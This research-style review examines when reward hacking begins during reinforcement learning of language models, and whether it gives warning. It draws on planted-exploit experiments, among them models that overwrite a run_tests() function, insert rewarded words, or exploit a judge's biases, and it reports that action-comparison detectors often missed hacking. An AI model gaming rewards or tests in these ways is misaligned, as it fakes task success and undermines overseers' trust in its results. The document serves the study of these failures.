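Work by Pan and colleagues is an early source of the argument that reward hacking can begin without warning. They built nine flawed proxy rewards in four simulated environments: traffic control, pandemic policy, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy, they trained policies whose parameter counts varied by two to four orders of magnitude, then measured the true reward.

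| Environment | Flaw in the proxy | Lower true reward? | Sharp transition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalizes acceleration too little | No | No |
| Traffic | Penalizes lane changes too little | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Uses speed instead of commute time | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Measures speed only near the merge | Yes | Yes |
| Pandemic | Gives too little weight to health | No | No |
| Pandemic | Ignores political cost | Yes | Yes |
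| Riverraid | Gives too little weight to smooth movement | No | No |
| Riverraid | Penalizes shooting | No | No |
| Insulin | Uses health risk instead of cost | Yes | No |

Five of the nine proxies lowered true reward, four of them sharply. In one traffic task, the policy controlled some of the cars joining a highway. The designers wanted short commutes, but the proxy rewarded high average speed. Small policies merged and slowed the other cars a little. Larger policies stopped their cars on the ramp. This raised the average speed because the many cars already on the highway kept moving, but the stopped cars never arrived.

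Most of the proxies weren't obviously bad. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation between proxy and true reward over 30 rollouts, once very early in training and once at the checkpoint with the highest proxy reward. The correlation was lower at the later checkpoint but usually still high, and across the four environments it was negative only for the proxy that replaced commute time with speed. However, a sample of 30 rollouts would miss a strategy used in 1% of rollouts about three times in four. The measurement also only compares rollouts of the same policy. If a policy stops its cars in every rollout, all the rollouts lose true reward, and the correlation among them can stay high.

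The sharp drops appeared between separately trained models, so they support the rare-event argument only indirectly. A larger policy may hack because it can carry out a strategy that is too difficult for a smaller one, rather than because it happened to find the exploit. Skalse and colleagues cite the results next to a schematic curve in which true reward rises and then drops as optimization continues, which makes the results look like observations of a single run. Pan and colleagues did vary training time in Riverraid, where the proxy and true rewards both rose at first and more training then lowered the true reward, but that experiment isn't among the four sharp transitions.

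Riverraid also produced the exploit that most resembles a chance discovery. One proxy rewarded the plane for surviving while shooting as little as possible, and larger policies generally did better on both this proxy and the game score. Some agents, however, earned a high proxy reward by exploiting a bug that froze the plane at the start of the level while the simulator kept running. Pan and colleagues still list this proxy as causing no misalignment because the general trend across model sizes was good, but a forecast based on that trend would have missed the bug.

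They also tested simple detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy. Each detector had at least one task on which it rated a problematic policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Hacking was therefore hard to detect without the true reward, even after it had begun.

### Lost stability and random jumps

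Ecologists and climate scientists have long disagreed about whether sudden changes give warning. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three causes of such changes. In *bifurcation-induced tipping*, slowly changing conditions make the system's current state unstable. In *noise-induced tipping*, the state remains stable but random fluctuations push the system out of it. In *rate-induced tipping*, conditions change too quickly for the system to keep up.

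Standard warning signs work for the first of these. Ritchie and Sieber (2016), in *Probability of noise and rate-induced tipping*, compare the system to a particle in a valley that gradually becomes shallower. The particle takes longer to return after each push, so it wanders further and its position stays closer to where it was a moment earlier. In the simplest model, with a restoring force α and noise of strength σ, the variance is σ²/(2α) and the correlation between positions a time τ apart is e^(−ατ). Both grow as α approaches zero, so an observer has a trend to follow.

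A random jump requires no change in α. The valley keeps its shape and the ordinary fluctuations stay the same until an unusual run of pushes in one direction carries the particle out. In *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* (2013), Carl Boettiger and Alan Hastings explain that the wait for a deviation of size L grows like exp(L²/σ²), whereas the final excursion lasts a time that grows only like log(L/σ). The system therefore looks normal for a very long time and then leaves the valley quickly. Ashwin and colleagues call such transitions "intrinsically unpredictable".

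That description applies to the date, not the probability. In *Ruelle-Pollicott Theory for Metastable Systems*, Chekroun and Lucarini (2026) give the chance of a jump within a period as 1 − exp(−Λ), where Λ is the jump rate accumulated over that period. The waiting-time model uses the same formula for the chance of discovery. They point out that the rate can be estimated from many trajectories or from a model of the system, but not from a single record from before the jump.

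They also show that the two mechanisms can act together. In their main example, recovery speed is proportional to the square root of the distance to the threshold, while the barrier against a jump is proportional to that distance raised to the power 1.5. When the distance shrinks to a quarter, recovery is half as fast but the barrier is an eighth as high. The jump rate depends exponentially on the barrier, so a jump can become likely while recovery still looks fairly normal.

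### Warning signs found in hindsight

Researchers who look for warning signs often start with systems that have already collapsed, which can produce apparent signs with no predictive value. Boettiger and Hastings (2012), in *Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy*, simulated populations that die out if they fall below a critical size. They held every parameter constant, so the populations did not lose stability and any collapse was due to chance. In the 266 populations that collapsed, variance and autocorrelation tended to rise shortly beforehand, more than in the simulations as a whole. Anyone studying only those 266 would have found apparent warnings of a loss of stability.

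John Drake, another ecologist, argued that such patterns might help to forecast random jumps. Boettiger and Hastings replied with simulations of a system that has only one stable state, so it cannot jump to another. Variance and autocorrelation also rose in this system before unusually large deviations. The pattern shows that a large deviation is under way, and most deviations end with a return to normal.

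The same mistake is easy to make with training runs. In the earlier example of an exploit with a one-in-a-million sampling probability, 23% of runs discover it within 1,000 steps. Suppose a training metric rises before onset in 80% of the runs that hack, but also rises in 60% of the runs that never do. A rise in the metric would then increase the chance of hacking only from 23% to about 28%. Boettiger and Hastings recommend replicated experiments, which include the cases where nothing happened. For reward hacking, this means including the runs that never hack in the comparison.

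Warning signs can also fail to appear when a system really is losing stability. Boerlijst, Oudman and de Roos (2013), in *Catastrophic Collapse Can Occur without Early Warning*, found simple ecological models in which the usual indicators give no warning of collapse. Chekroun and Lucarini constructed the opposite case, a system whose variance rose nearly a thousandfold although it came no closer to any threshold.

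### How far the analogy reaches

The analogy with random jumps fits best when the probability of sampling an exploit is constant and very small, because the chance of discovering it at each step then stays the same until it is found. As with a jump, a forecaster could estimate the probability of discovery from many runs or from a model, but couldn't tell from one reward curve when the exploit will appear.

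The analogy is loose in other respects. Every update changes a policy in training, so the policy is not in a stable state, and ordinary learning can produce the classic warning signs. For a reward of 0 or 1 and a success rate s, the variance is s(1 − s). It rises from 0.16 to 0.25 as honest success improves from 20% to 50%, then falls to 0.09 at 90%. Rising reward variance may therefore mean only that the model is getting better at the task.

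The honest policy may not be stable in the technical sense. If an exploit earns more than the average attempt, the expected update already favours it, however slightly. The policy is then more like a particle on a nearly flat slope than one in a valley, though competition from honest solutions can sometimes push it back. A policy can also produce a complete exploit in a single rollout, without passing through the positions in between as a particle crossing a barrier must, so even the brief excursion before a jump may be missing.

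However, researchers can measure much more than reward during a training run. A rising probability of sampling the exploit, for example, would be comparable to a valley getting shallower. Beigi and colleagues report internal signals that rise before sustained hacking.

### Hacking that grows smoothly

Some reward hacking, however, is gradual and quite predictable. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) studied language models trained against a *reward model*, a network trained to predict which answers people prefer. They used a large reward model in place of human judges so that they could measure the true reward, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. As they optimized against a small model, the large model's score rose and then fell, a pattern known as *over-optimization*.

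The curves had simple formulas. Let d be the square root of the *KL divergence*, a measure of how far the optimized policy has moved from the initial one. When Gao and colleagues sampled n answers and kept the one with the highest proxy score, the true reward followed

R = d(α − βd),

with constants α and β that depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = α/(2β). Under reinforcement learning, β log d replaces βd. They chose the first formula using samples of up to 1,000 answers, then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. The constants also changed smoothly with the size of the reward model.

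*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) extends this to the amount of training data. It finds that the achievable gain grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of preference comparisons used to train the reward model and K is the allowed KL divergence. The fits explain 97% to 99% of the variation. Because the formula uses the logarithm of M, ten times as many comparisons support only about 2.3 more units of divergence.

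The timing of over-optimization can be regular too. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), researchers repeatedly updated a reward model that gave only a numerical score, and the policy over-optimized each new version within 200 training steps. The shape of the curve still varies between setups. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that true reward fell from the start in some cases and recovered suddenly after a long flat or declining stretch in others.

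A learned reward model's errors and a rare exploit differ in how often the policy encounters them. A learned reward model is slightly wrong about almost every answer, so every batch contains the error and every update can exploit it. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, both are normally distributed, and the noise has a quarter of the true reward's variance, then on average 80% of any gain on the proxy is real, from the first step onwards. Someone who measured both rewards early could see the gap opening and extrapolate it. With a rare exploit, all of the gain is real until the policy discovers the exploit, so there is no early gap to extrapolate.

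A rare exploit can still produce a smooth reward curve if the optimizer doesn't have to find it by sampling. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible outputs. The initially rare one has the lowest true quality but a proxy reward of 0.64, compared with 0.62 and 0.48 for the others. An ideal optimizer multiplies each output's starting probability by a factor that depends on its reward, so the rare output's share grows smoothly as optimization gets stronger. A training run, by contrast, has to sample the rare output before it can reinforce it.

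The type of reward therefore doesn't determine whether hacking will be gradual. An exploit of a coding test can grow smoothly if the policy samples it in every batch, and a learned reward model can have both widespread small errors and a rare phrase that it scores far too high. Gao and colleagues' successful prediction covers samples of up to 60,000 answers. A phrase that occurs once in ten million answers would appear in only about 0.6% of samples that large, so their curve could fit perfectly even if such a phrase existed.

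## Controlled experiments with planted exploits

Researchers can study reward hacking under known conditions by planting an exploit, a deliberate flaw in the reward. Because they know the flaw, they can recognize every hack, count hacks from the first training step, and estimate how often the policy produces them before training. These experiments can therefore show how long discovery and amplification take, at least for exploits the model can find.

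### One rewarded word

In May 2026, Prime Intellect trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small language model, for 100 steps with 128 outputs per step. In the simplest version, the prompt asked for a story about an ancient forest, and a hidden part of the reward went to any story that contained a particular word, which the prompt didn't mention. Since a word is either in a story or not, nobody has to judge whether an output is a hack. The researchers tried six words, each in its own training run.

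| Rewarded word | Share of stories before training | Steps until half the stories contained it |
|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 (47.7% at step 100) |

Prime Intellect concludes that there is "no rarity floor" for hacks and that rare words take off as common ones do, only later. It finds that above a baseline of about 1%, each doubling of the baseline makes takeoff come three to five steps sooner. Below 1%, it finds that the relationship flattens, which it attributes to an early "search" phase that takes up most of the time.

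The numbers don't fit that last description well, because each halving of the baseline generally adds more steps as the exploit gets rarer. Each halving adds about 3 steps between "forgotten" and "midnight", about 15 between "midnight" and "ocean", and more than 55 between "copper" and "Tuesday". The trend looks flat only between "ocean" and "copper", which had one run each and nearly the same baseline.

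The baselines are also uncertain. All six are multiples of 1/640, as one would expect if the researchers counted words in 640 stories, or five batches of 128. In that case "ocean" appeared three times, "copper" twice and "Tuesday" once. A single occurrence in 640 is compatible with a true rate from about 0.004% to 0.87%, so even the order of the three rare words is in doubt. The researchers picked the words by trial and error to cover a range of frequencies, and the table includes no word with a measured baseline of zero. The claim about a rarity floor is therefore untested for words that the model doesn't produce in a sample of that size.

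### Where the delay arises

The forest experiment is close to the two-strategy model behind the growth laws, because a story either contains the word and earns the bonus or doesn't. Under those laws, the time to reach one half grows roughly as ln(1/p), 1/√p or 1/p, depending on the algorithm. The first corresponds to an ordinary logistic curve. The table below compares each law with the data, using the average of the growth rates that law implies for "forgotten" and "midnight" as the rate for every word.

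| Word | Observed | ln(1/p) law | 1/√p law | 1/p law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| forgotten | 11 | 11 | 9 | 6 |
| midnight | 18 | 18 | 22 | 26 |
| ocean | 44 | 24 | 40 | 82 |
| copper | 45 | 25 | 49 | 121 |
| Tuesday | over 100 | 28 | 70 | 238 |

The logistic curve fits the two common words almost exactly, with growth rates of 0.224 and 0.230 per step, but it puts "ocean" and "copper" about 20 steps too early and "Tuesday" more than 70. The 1/p law errs in the other direction. The 1/√p law, which holds for GRPO with very large groups, comes closest for the rare words but is worse than the logistic curve for the common ones. Five single runs with such uncertain baselines can't settle which law is right, but they show that a forecast based only on common exploits could be wrong by a factor of two or three even for exploits that are not very rare.

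The wait for each word to first appear explains little of this gap. At the measured baselines and 128 stories per step, the expected wait is about 2 steps for "ocean", 3 for "copper" and 6 for "Tuesday". Even "Tuesday" has about a 95% chance of appearing at least once by step 15. Adding these waits to the logistic predictions gives about 26, 28 and 34 steps, far less than the observed times.

Most of the delay seems to come after the first sample, while the word is still uncommon. "Midnight" took 18 steps to rise from 1.56% to 50%. If the rare words rose as fast once they reached 1.56%, then "ocean" was below that level for 26 of its 44 steps, "copper" for 27 of its 45, and "Tuesday" for more than 80. During this period, many updates don't contain the word. If each rewarded "Tuesday" raised the word's probability by 10%, the word would need about 17 samples to get from 0.16% to 0.78%, the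 rate at which it appears about once per step. Those samples would take 44 steps on average, with a standard deviation of about 12. The 10% is only an illustration, but the calculation shows that early amplification can be slow and noisy even when discovery is quick.

This reading depends on the baselines being roughly right. If the true rate of "Tuesday" were 0.02%, a sample of 640 stories would still contain the word at least once about 12% of the time, and the mean wait for discovery in training would be 39 steps. In that case, discovery could account for much of the delay.

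Rarity may not be the only reason "Tuesday" was slow. When Prime Intellect rewarded it, the shares of nine other tracked words changed by more than five percentage points, with "iron" up by 20 and "seven" up by 12. The model seems to have switched to a different kind of story in which a weekday made sense. Rewarding "copper" caused almost no such changes, since a forest tale can easily include a copper key. Deng and colleagues found that starting frequency is an even weaker guide when the recipes differ.

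### Competition from the intended task

In its other experiments, Prime Intellect gave the model a legitimate way to earn reward as well. The prompts asked for short texts that met checkable conditions, such as containing no commas or having exactly five sentences, and the hidden word was "silver". The total reward was

(1 − w) × task score + w × hidden reward,

where w is the weight of the hidden part and the hidden reward is 1 if the text contains "silver" and 0 otherwise. The researchers then kept the prompt the same and changed how they calculated the task score.

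| How the task was scored | Task score during training | Steps until half the texts contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Must pass every check | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
| Only the easiest check | 1.0 from the start | 47 |
| Must pass any one check | 1.0 from the start | 51 |
| Average of all checks | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average of seven checks | Rose from 0.72 to 0.9 | 77 |

Hacking was fastest when the task was impossible and slowest when the model could steadily improve at it. This fits Prime Intellect's view that the two rewards compete.

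The way GRPO scales rewards would produce such an effect, because the same hidden reward counts for much less when task scores also vary. Suppose one text in a group of 16 contains "silver". If all 16 have the same task score, that text is about 3.9 standard deviations above the group's average, however small w is. If the task scores have a standard deviation of 0.1 and w is 0.1, a text with "silver" and an average task score is only about 1 standard deviation above.

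The researchers tried to block the exploit by adding a condition that no word could contain the letter "v", which "silver" violates. This made a high task score harder to reach, and the model hacked more.

A system message telling the model not to write about metals also brought hacking forward, to step 41, compared with step 64 without a message. With a message permitting the model to optimize for any scoring pattern, hacking took off at step 51. A larger model, with 3 billion parameters, didn't hack within 100 steps when given the same permission. These appear to be single runs. The two ordinary "silver" runs, one in each set of experiments, crossed one half at steps 58 and 64, so differences of a few steps mean little, but the gap between 38 and 77 is harder to attribute to noise.

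Whether an easy task protects against hacking depends on how the exploit earns reward. Lyu and colleagues trained the same policies on easy and hard problems in 12 matched pairs of runs. Hacking set in on the hard problems in seven pairs and on the easy problems in none. Their exploits earned the same reward as a correct answer, so on easy problems, where most answers were correct, a hack earned little more than the other answers in its group. By contrast, "silver" earned a bonus on top of the task score, so adding it still raised the reward when every text passed the checks.

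Prime Intellect also reports that the variance of the hidden reward within a group peaked within two steps of take-off, when "silver" appeared in 34% to 58% of texts. This follows from arithmetic, because the variance of a reward of 0 or 1 is largest when half the texts earn it, and the researchers define take-off as the point when that share crosses one half. The peak confirms that the update signal is strongest there, but it gives no more warning than the share itself.

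### A loophole in a coding environment

A single word is a very artificial exploit. Another team planted a more realistic one in problems from LeetCode, a website for practising coding interviews. The grading program called a function named run_tests(), and the model could replace the real tests by defining its own function with that name. The prompt mentioned the function's name but not the loophole. The researchers trained Qwen 3 4B, a small model from Alibaba, with GRPO for 200 steps.

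Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its attempts. Hacking set in during every run without countermeasures, after about 80 to 100 steps. The trained models hacked on about 79% of new problems, and on another 14% they solved the problem correctly but still replaced the tests.

The researchers sampled 256 rollouts per step, so a rate of 0.09% means about 0.23 attempts per step. The first attempt should come after about 5 steps on average, and there is about a 95% chance that it comes by step 13. Hacking would then usually take at least 65 more steps of amplification to become common. However, the 0.09% includes failed attempts, which earn no reward. If only one attempt in ten succeeded, the first rewarded hack would take about 44 steps on average, or roughly half the time to onset. Separating the wait for the first rewarded hack from the amplification that follows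 requires knowing the rate of successful hacks.

### Cheating examples in earlier training data

The starting rate can depend heavily on a small amount of earlier training data. Khalifa and colleagues had o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, produce about 16,000 worked examples of their arithmetic game. When o4-mini couldn't find a solution, it sometimes edited the test or returned True. Following common practice, the researchers kept only the 15,599 examples that passed the tests. About 1.2% of these (some 187) were cheats that nobody had asked for.

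The researchers first trained eight models by reinforcement learning without these examples, and only two learned to hack. They then fine-tuned the other models on the examples before reinforcement learning. Hacking rates started near zero, and the models that learned to hack did so within 100 steps. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B reached hacking rates of 80% to 90% during training, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 96% in the final evaluation. Two smaller models, Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B, stayed below 20%, and Llama 3.1 8B hardly hacked.

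In the most informative comparison, Khalifa and colleagues removed the cheats from Qwen2.5-7B's fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning. Hacking stayed near zero throughout, and the model solved about 78% of the problems honestly. The reward function and its loophole were identical in both cases, so no one could have predicted the difference by inspecting the reward alone.

Each training step used eight rollouts for each of 32 problems, or 256 in total. If the fine-tuned model cheated at the same rate as in its fine-tuning examples, it would have produced about three cheats per step and discovered the exploit immediately. Even at a hundredth of that rate, the mean wait for the first cheat would have been only about 33 steps. The clean model's near-zero hacking rate could mean that it never sampled a successful hack, or that it sampled a few that training didn't amplify.

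In another test, the researchers fixed the fine-tuning set at 2,000 examples and made 5%, 10% or 20% of them cheats. Hacking began earlier when the share of cheats was higher in all three small models. The share of cheats seems to matter more than their number. For Llama 3.2 3B, 100 cheats among 2,000 examples eventually led to hacking in about 80% of attempts, while the 187 cheats in the full set led to hacking in less than 20% of attempts.

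### Planted preferences in a judge

Wang and colleagues ran their experiments with planted judge preferences in the CHERRL environment, which adds a bonus of 0.5 to answers with the chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B on two sets of tasks, health questions and general instructions, with four features. The model hacked the reward in six of the eight runs.

| Tasks | Feature that earned the bonus | Onset step | Odds ratio |
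|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Warm or polite phrases | 68 | 1.02 |
| Health | Certain words | 91 | 0.91 |
| Instructions | Certain words | 116 | 1.09 |
| Instructions | Three-part layout | 301 | 0.86 |
| Health | Self-praise | 460 | 0.57 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 478 | 0.53 |
| Instructions | Warm or polite phrases | none | – |
| Health | Three-part layout | none | – |

The *odds ratio* in the last column, computed from the first 60 steps, is the odds that a good answer shows the feature divided by the odds that a bad answer does. A value of 1 means the feature is equally common in both, and 0.5 means its odds are half as high among good answers. Onset tended to come later when the odds ratio was lower. A likely reason is that reinforcing good answers also reinforces features found mostly in them, while a feature found mostly in bad answers loses part of its bonus to their lower scores.

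The rank correlation between odds ratio and onset is about −0.83. With only six runs, a correlation that strong in either direction would arise by chance about 6% of the time. But within each set of tasks, the order matches the explanation's prediction. The odds ratio comes from the early part of the same run, so a forecaster could use it only after training has started.

The long delays before onset in this table's six runs must come mainly from slow amplification, not late discovery. Wang and colleagues could calculate these odds ratios only because the features already appeared in both good and bad answers during the first 60 steps. The policy had therefore found even self-praise hundreds of steps before its onset, which came after step 450.

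The experiments also varied the size of the bonus. In the runs that rewarded certain words in health answers, onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The step at which 20% of outputs used the words also fell, from 139 to 93 to 80, so the larger bonus did speed up hacking. In the runs that rewarded a three-part layout, onset fell from step 316 to 301 to 262, but the 20% mark stayed at about step 170.

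The definition of onset may explain why these two measures disagree. It requires the bonus to raise the average score by a fixed amount, such as 0.1. With a bonus of 0.3, a third of outputs must earn it to reach that amount, but with a bonus of 1.0, only a tenth must. If the researchers used the same thresholds throughout, a larger bonus would make the recorded onset earlier even if the behaviour spread no faster.

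The layout also spread unusually slowly. When the researchers asked Qwen3-4B to show each feature, it succeeded in 66% of trials for the layout and 95% to 100% for the other three. A model can therefore find an exploit early and still take a long time to learn to carry it out reliably.

Wang and colleagues suspect that the features were too rare in the tasks used for the two runs without hacking, and that hacking might have begun with much longer training. This is plausible, since polite phrases are common in health advice but unusual in answers to formatting instructions. These runs may be the closest that CHERRL comes to the rare-event regime, but when a run ends without hacking, we can't tell whether the policy had not yet discovered the exploit, was amplifying the feature very slowly or was moving away from it.

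### Models that would not hack

In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, models trained on coding problems with planted exploits learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt explicitly asked them to look for hacks. There were about 750 problems and 26 types of exploit, some as simple as adding a particular comment to the code. Every problem included a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The researchers trained Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters and varied the mix of exploits and the training settings. In some versions, the models could try again after feedback on a first attempt.

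In one example run, the measure of hacking grew about one-fifth as fast as the reward. Even that overstates the hacking, because the measure also counted genuine but faulty attempts that passed weak tests.

The models were capable of more exploits than they used unprompted. EleutherAI fine-tuned Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open model from OpenAI, on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on another 13. When the prompt asked them to look for exploits, both found about 35%. Without that request, GPT-OSS still exploited about 25% of cases, while Qwen fell below 5%. Testing whether a model can hack when asked would therefore be a poor way to estimate how often it will sample a hack in training.

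For its next study, EleutherAI replaced reinforcement learning with fine-tuning on exploits, partly because that gave a much more predictable learning curve. At the first checkpoint, the model produced two successful hacks in about 10,000 attempts at problems with exploits that were not in the training examples. Four types of exploit didn't appear until step 25 or later. Many of the early hacks looked accidental. At step 15, 62.5% of the hacks came with no reasoning about exploits, compared with 16.7% at step 44. If the same happens in reinforcement learning, the first rewarded hack may be odd code written in an honest attempt to solve the problem, with no sign of an exploit in the reasoning.

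In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK's AI Security Institute separate knowledge of an exploit from the tendency to try it. They trained four models in a coding environment with three loopholes. When the prompt described the loopholes and told the models not to use them, all four learned to hack under most settings. In another version, the researchers removed the descriptions from the prompt and instead fine-tuned the models on about 70,000 artificial documents about the loopholes.

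This fine-tuning taught the models about the exploits but mostly didn't make them more likely to hack before reinforcement learning. Both models from the open OLMo 3 family then learned to hack in both of their runs, while GPT-OSS 20B and 120B didn't learn to hack in either of theirs. To get even this result, Golechha and colleagues had to use larger groups and let each update raise the probability of rare outputs by more. The failure to learn hacking also depends on the environment, because GPT-OSS 120B has found hacks without documents or hints in a more varied set of coding tasks that began with easier exploits.

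### Why rare exploits are expensive to study

To study hacking, researchers need it to happen, so they tend to change the training recipe until it does. Prime Intellect chose words that the model already used, Golechha and colleagues encouraged exploration, and Lyu and colleagues added the exploits to the fine-tuning data. The onset dates they report are therefore typical of recipes in which hacking was likely, and are little help in estimating how often an ordinary recipe would lead to hacking.

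Most of these exploits are far from the rare-event regime, as the expected number of samples per run shows. The figures below are calculated as if the rate stayed at its starting value.

| Exploit | Starting rate | Rollouts per run | Expected samples per run |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Tuesday" in Prime Intellect's forest stories | 0.16% | 12,800 | 20 |
| Replacing the LeetCode tests | 0.09% | 51,200 | 46 |
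| All 14 families of tricks in the unmodified model of Lyu and colleagues | 0.011% | 76,800 | 8 |

Even the last row lies outside the rare-event regime, yet none of those tricks took hold in 300 steps. When Lyu and colleagues added the tricks to the fine-tuning data, more of them took hold as their share of the examples increased. Of 112 combinations of run and trick, none reached onset when the trick made up 0.3% of the examples, two did at 1.2% and seven at 4%. The onset step was roughly inversely proportional to the number of rewarded samples of the trick that the starting policy produced per step. Each trick that reached onset had already earned hundreds of rewards, so a single lucky sample would have made almost no difference in that setup.

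Finding a rarer exploit in a small experiment would be affordable. Prime Intellect puts the cost of a 100-step run at 64 cents. A word with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in 78 such runs, or once for every $50 of training. Measuring that probability beforehand would be harder, since a sample of ten million stories would contain the word only about ten times. After its discovery, the word would still have to spread, which might take more than 100 steps. "Tuesday" started about 1,600 times more common than a one-in-a-million word and didn't reach half of the stories in 100 steps.

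A direct test of whether chance discovery determines when hacking begins would need an exploit that the policy samples rarely at first but that becomes common after only a few rewarded samples. It would also need enough repeated runs to include many in which the policy never samples the exploit.

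## Repeated training runs: how much the timing of sudden learning varies

A skill can appear suddenly in training because of a lucky event, or because slow progress that the usual scores don't measure reaches a threshold. Both look the same in a single run, with a flat curve followed by a jump. Researchers can often tell them apart by repeating the run, because the timing of the jump varies much more when it depends on luck than when it depends on steady progress. Most of the evidence concerns ordinary skills, such as arithmetic and copying text, rather than exploits.

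### The spread of onset dates as a test

If the hazard is constant, some runs jump very early and others very late, and the standard deviation of the waiting time is about equal to its mean. Almost no runs jump early if a hidden quantity has to build up first, and most jump at around the same time. One case in between is a jump that requires k chance events, one after another, each with the same constant hazard. The standard deviation is then the mean divided by √k, or half the mean for four events.

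The number of runs needed to rule out a constant hazard depends on how tightly the dates cluster. The figures below are for a test with a 5% false-alarm rate and an 80% chance of detecting a hazard that isn't constant. They assume that every run eventually jumps and that the waiting times follow a Weibull distribution, a standard family in which the hazard can rise or fall over time.

| Standard deviation divided by mean | Runs needed |
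|---|---|
| 0.25 | about 4 |
| 0.5 | about 10 |
| 0.75 | about 50 |
| 0.9 | about 400 |

Most studies of sudden learning use ten runs per setting or fewer. That is enough to recognize tight clustering in when the learning happens, but not enough to distinguish a noisy build-up from pure chance.

Leaving out runs that end before the jump can distort the test. If training is short compared with the mean wait, the remaining runs will jump at times spread almost evenly over training, with a standard deviation of only about 58% of their mean. That narrow spread would suggest a build-up even if there was none.

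A wide spread in jump times can also mislead, because runs with different starting weights may build up to the jump at different speeds. Researchers can check for this by restarting several runs from one checkpoint saved during the plateau. If there is a build-up, the restarted runs should jump at similar times, and the average remaining wait is shorter than it was at the start of training, whereas under a constant hazard it is the same.

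### Runs that split into two groups

A *random seed* fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the starting weights and the order of the data. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small language models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds for each model size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs split into a group that usually got the longer sums right and a group that rarely did. The split also appeared in a continuous measure based on the models' prediction errors, so all-or-nothing scoring didn't cause it.

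They found a similar split in the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B. They made 80 copies, gave each new random weights in its last attention layer and output layer, and continued training on a mixture of news and multiple-choice questions. When questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies scored near zero. At 10%, one group stayed near zero and another scored 25% or more. Above 20%, every copy scored around 25% or better. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the groups differed mainly in whether they had learned to answer in the required format.

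A constant hazard would produce two such groups if training stopped before every run had jumped. However, Zhao and colleagues measured performance at the end of training, not when each run jumped. Their work on English grammar also suggests another explanation. Models learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fitted both the correct rule and a simpler wrong one. With certain training mixtures, some runs ended up applying the wrong rule almost every time. Those runs had settled on another solution, so chance delay probably doesn't explain why they hadn't learned the correct rule.

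In the addition experiments, the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually with model size, even where the most common score jumped. Someone with enough runs of smaller models could therefore have estimated the chance of success at the next size up, though not the result of a particular run.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, examined when models learned particular tasks during training. They used Pythia, a family of open language models with checkpoints saved throughout training, and compared ten seeds at each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model saw a string, followed by the same string without its last token, and had to supply that token. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned this, while some smaller models never did. Larger models learned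 it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at widely different points in training.

Baherwani and colleagues plot these dates but don't give a standard deviation. Ten runs could rule out a constant hazard only if the standard deviation were about half the mean or less. The same model learned to complete different strings at different steps, so the dates also depend on the prompt. "Randomly" in the title therefore means that the date varies between seeds, which would also happen if each set of starting weights led to its own rate of build-up.

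Their other experiments show that the length of a plateau is partly systematic. A transformer's *attention pattern* determines which earlier tokens it draws on at each position, and the jumps coincided with the model learning the right pattern. In an artificial task, the plateau was longer when the model had to search through more context. When the researchers biased attention towards the correct pattern, the plateau shrank to about 100 steps regardless of context length. They suspect that each attention head searches for the pattern independently, so more heads make success more likely. If so, a model's hazard would be the sum of its heads' hazards, and both chance and systematic causes would affect the plateau's length.

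### A million runs without an early success

Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) ran the most direct test in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*. They trained networks to predict whether a hidden subset of the bits in a random string contained an odd or even number of ones. A guess based on any other subset, even one that is nearly right, does no better than chance. Accuracy therefore stays flat for a long time and then jumps, as it would if the network were trying subsets at random.

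In a random search, each step would have the same chance of success, so many runs would succeed very early. In a million runs, Barak and colleagues saw none that succeeded much sooner than the median, although some took far longer. They also trained networks repeatedly from the same starting weights on different random data. These runs finished at similar times, so most of the variation came from the starting weights. Their mathematical analysis explains these results by showing that the average update contains a small but consistent push towards the correct bits long before accuracy improves.

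Studies of *grokking*, in which a network memorizes its training examples and only much later learns the general rule, mostly find tight clustering as well. Kataria (2026), in *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition*, ran ten settings with five seeds each. The standard deviation of the onset time was 8% of the mean in the median setting and 18% in the most variable one. If the hazard were constant, the chance of five runs clustering even as tightly as 18% would be well under 1%. In *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026), nine runs reached onset after 3,398 steps on average, with a standard deviation of 361 steps, or 11% of the mean.

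Pooling runs with different settings can hide this regularity. Kataria also fitted a Weibull model to 356 such runs and found that the hazard rose only mildly, with a shape parameter of 1.4. That corresponds to a standard deviation of about 72% of the mean, far more than between repeats of one setting. Much of the apparent randomness must therefore come from differences between settings that the model doesn't capture.

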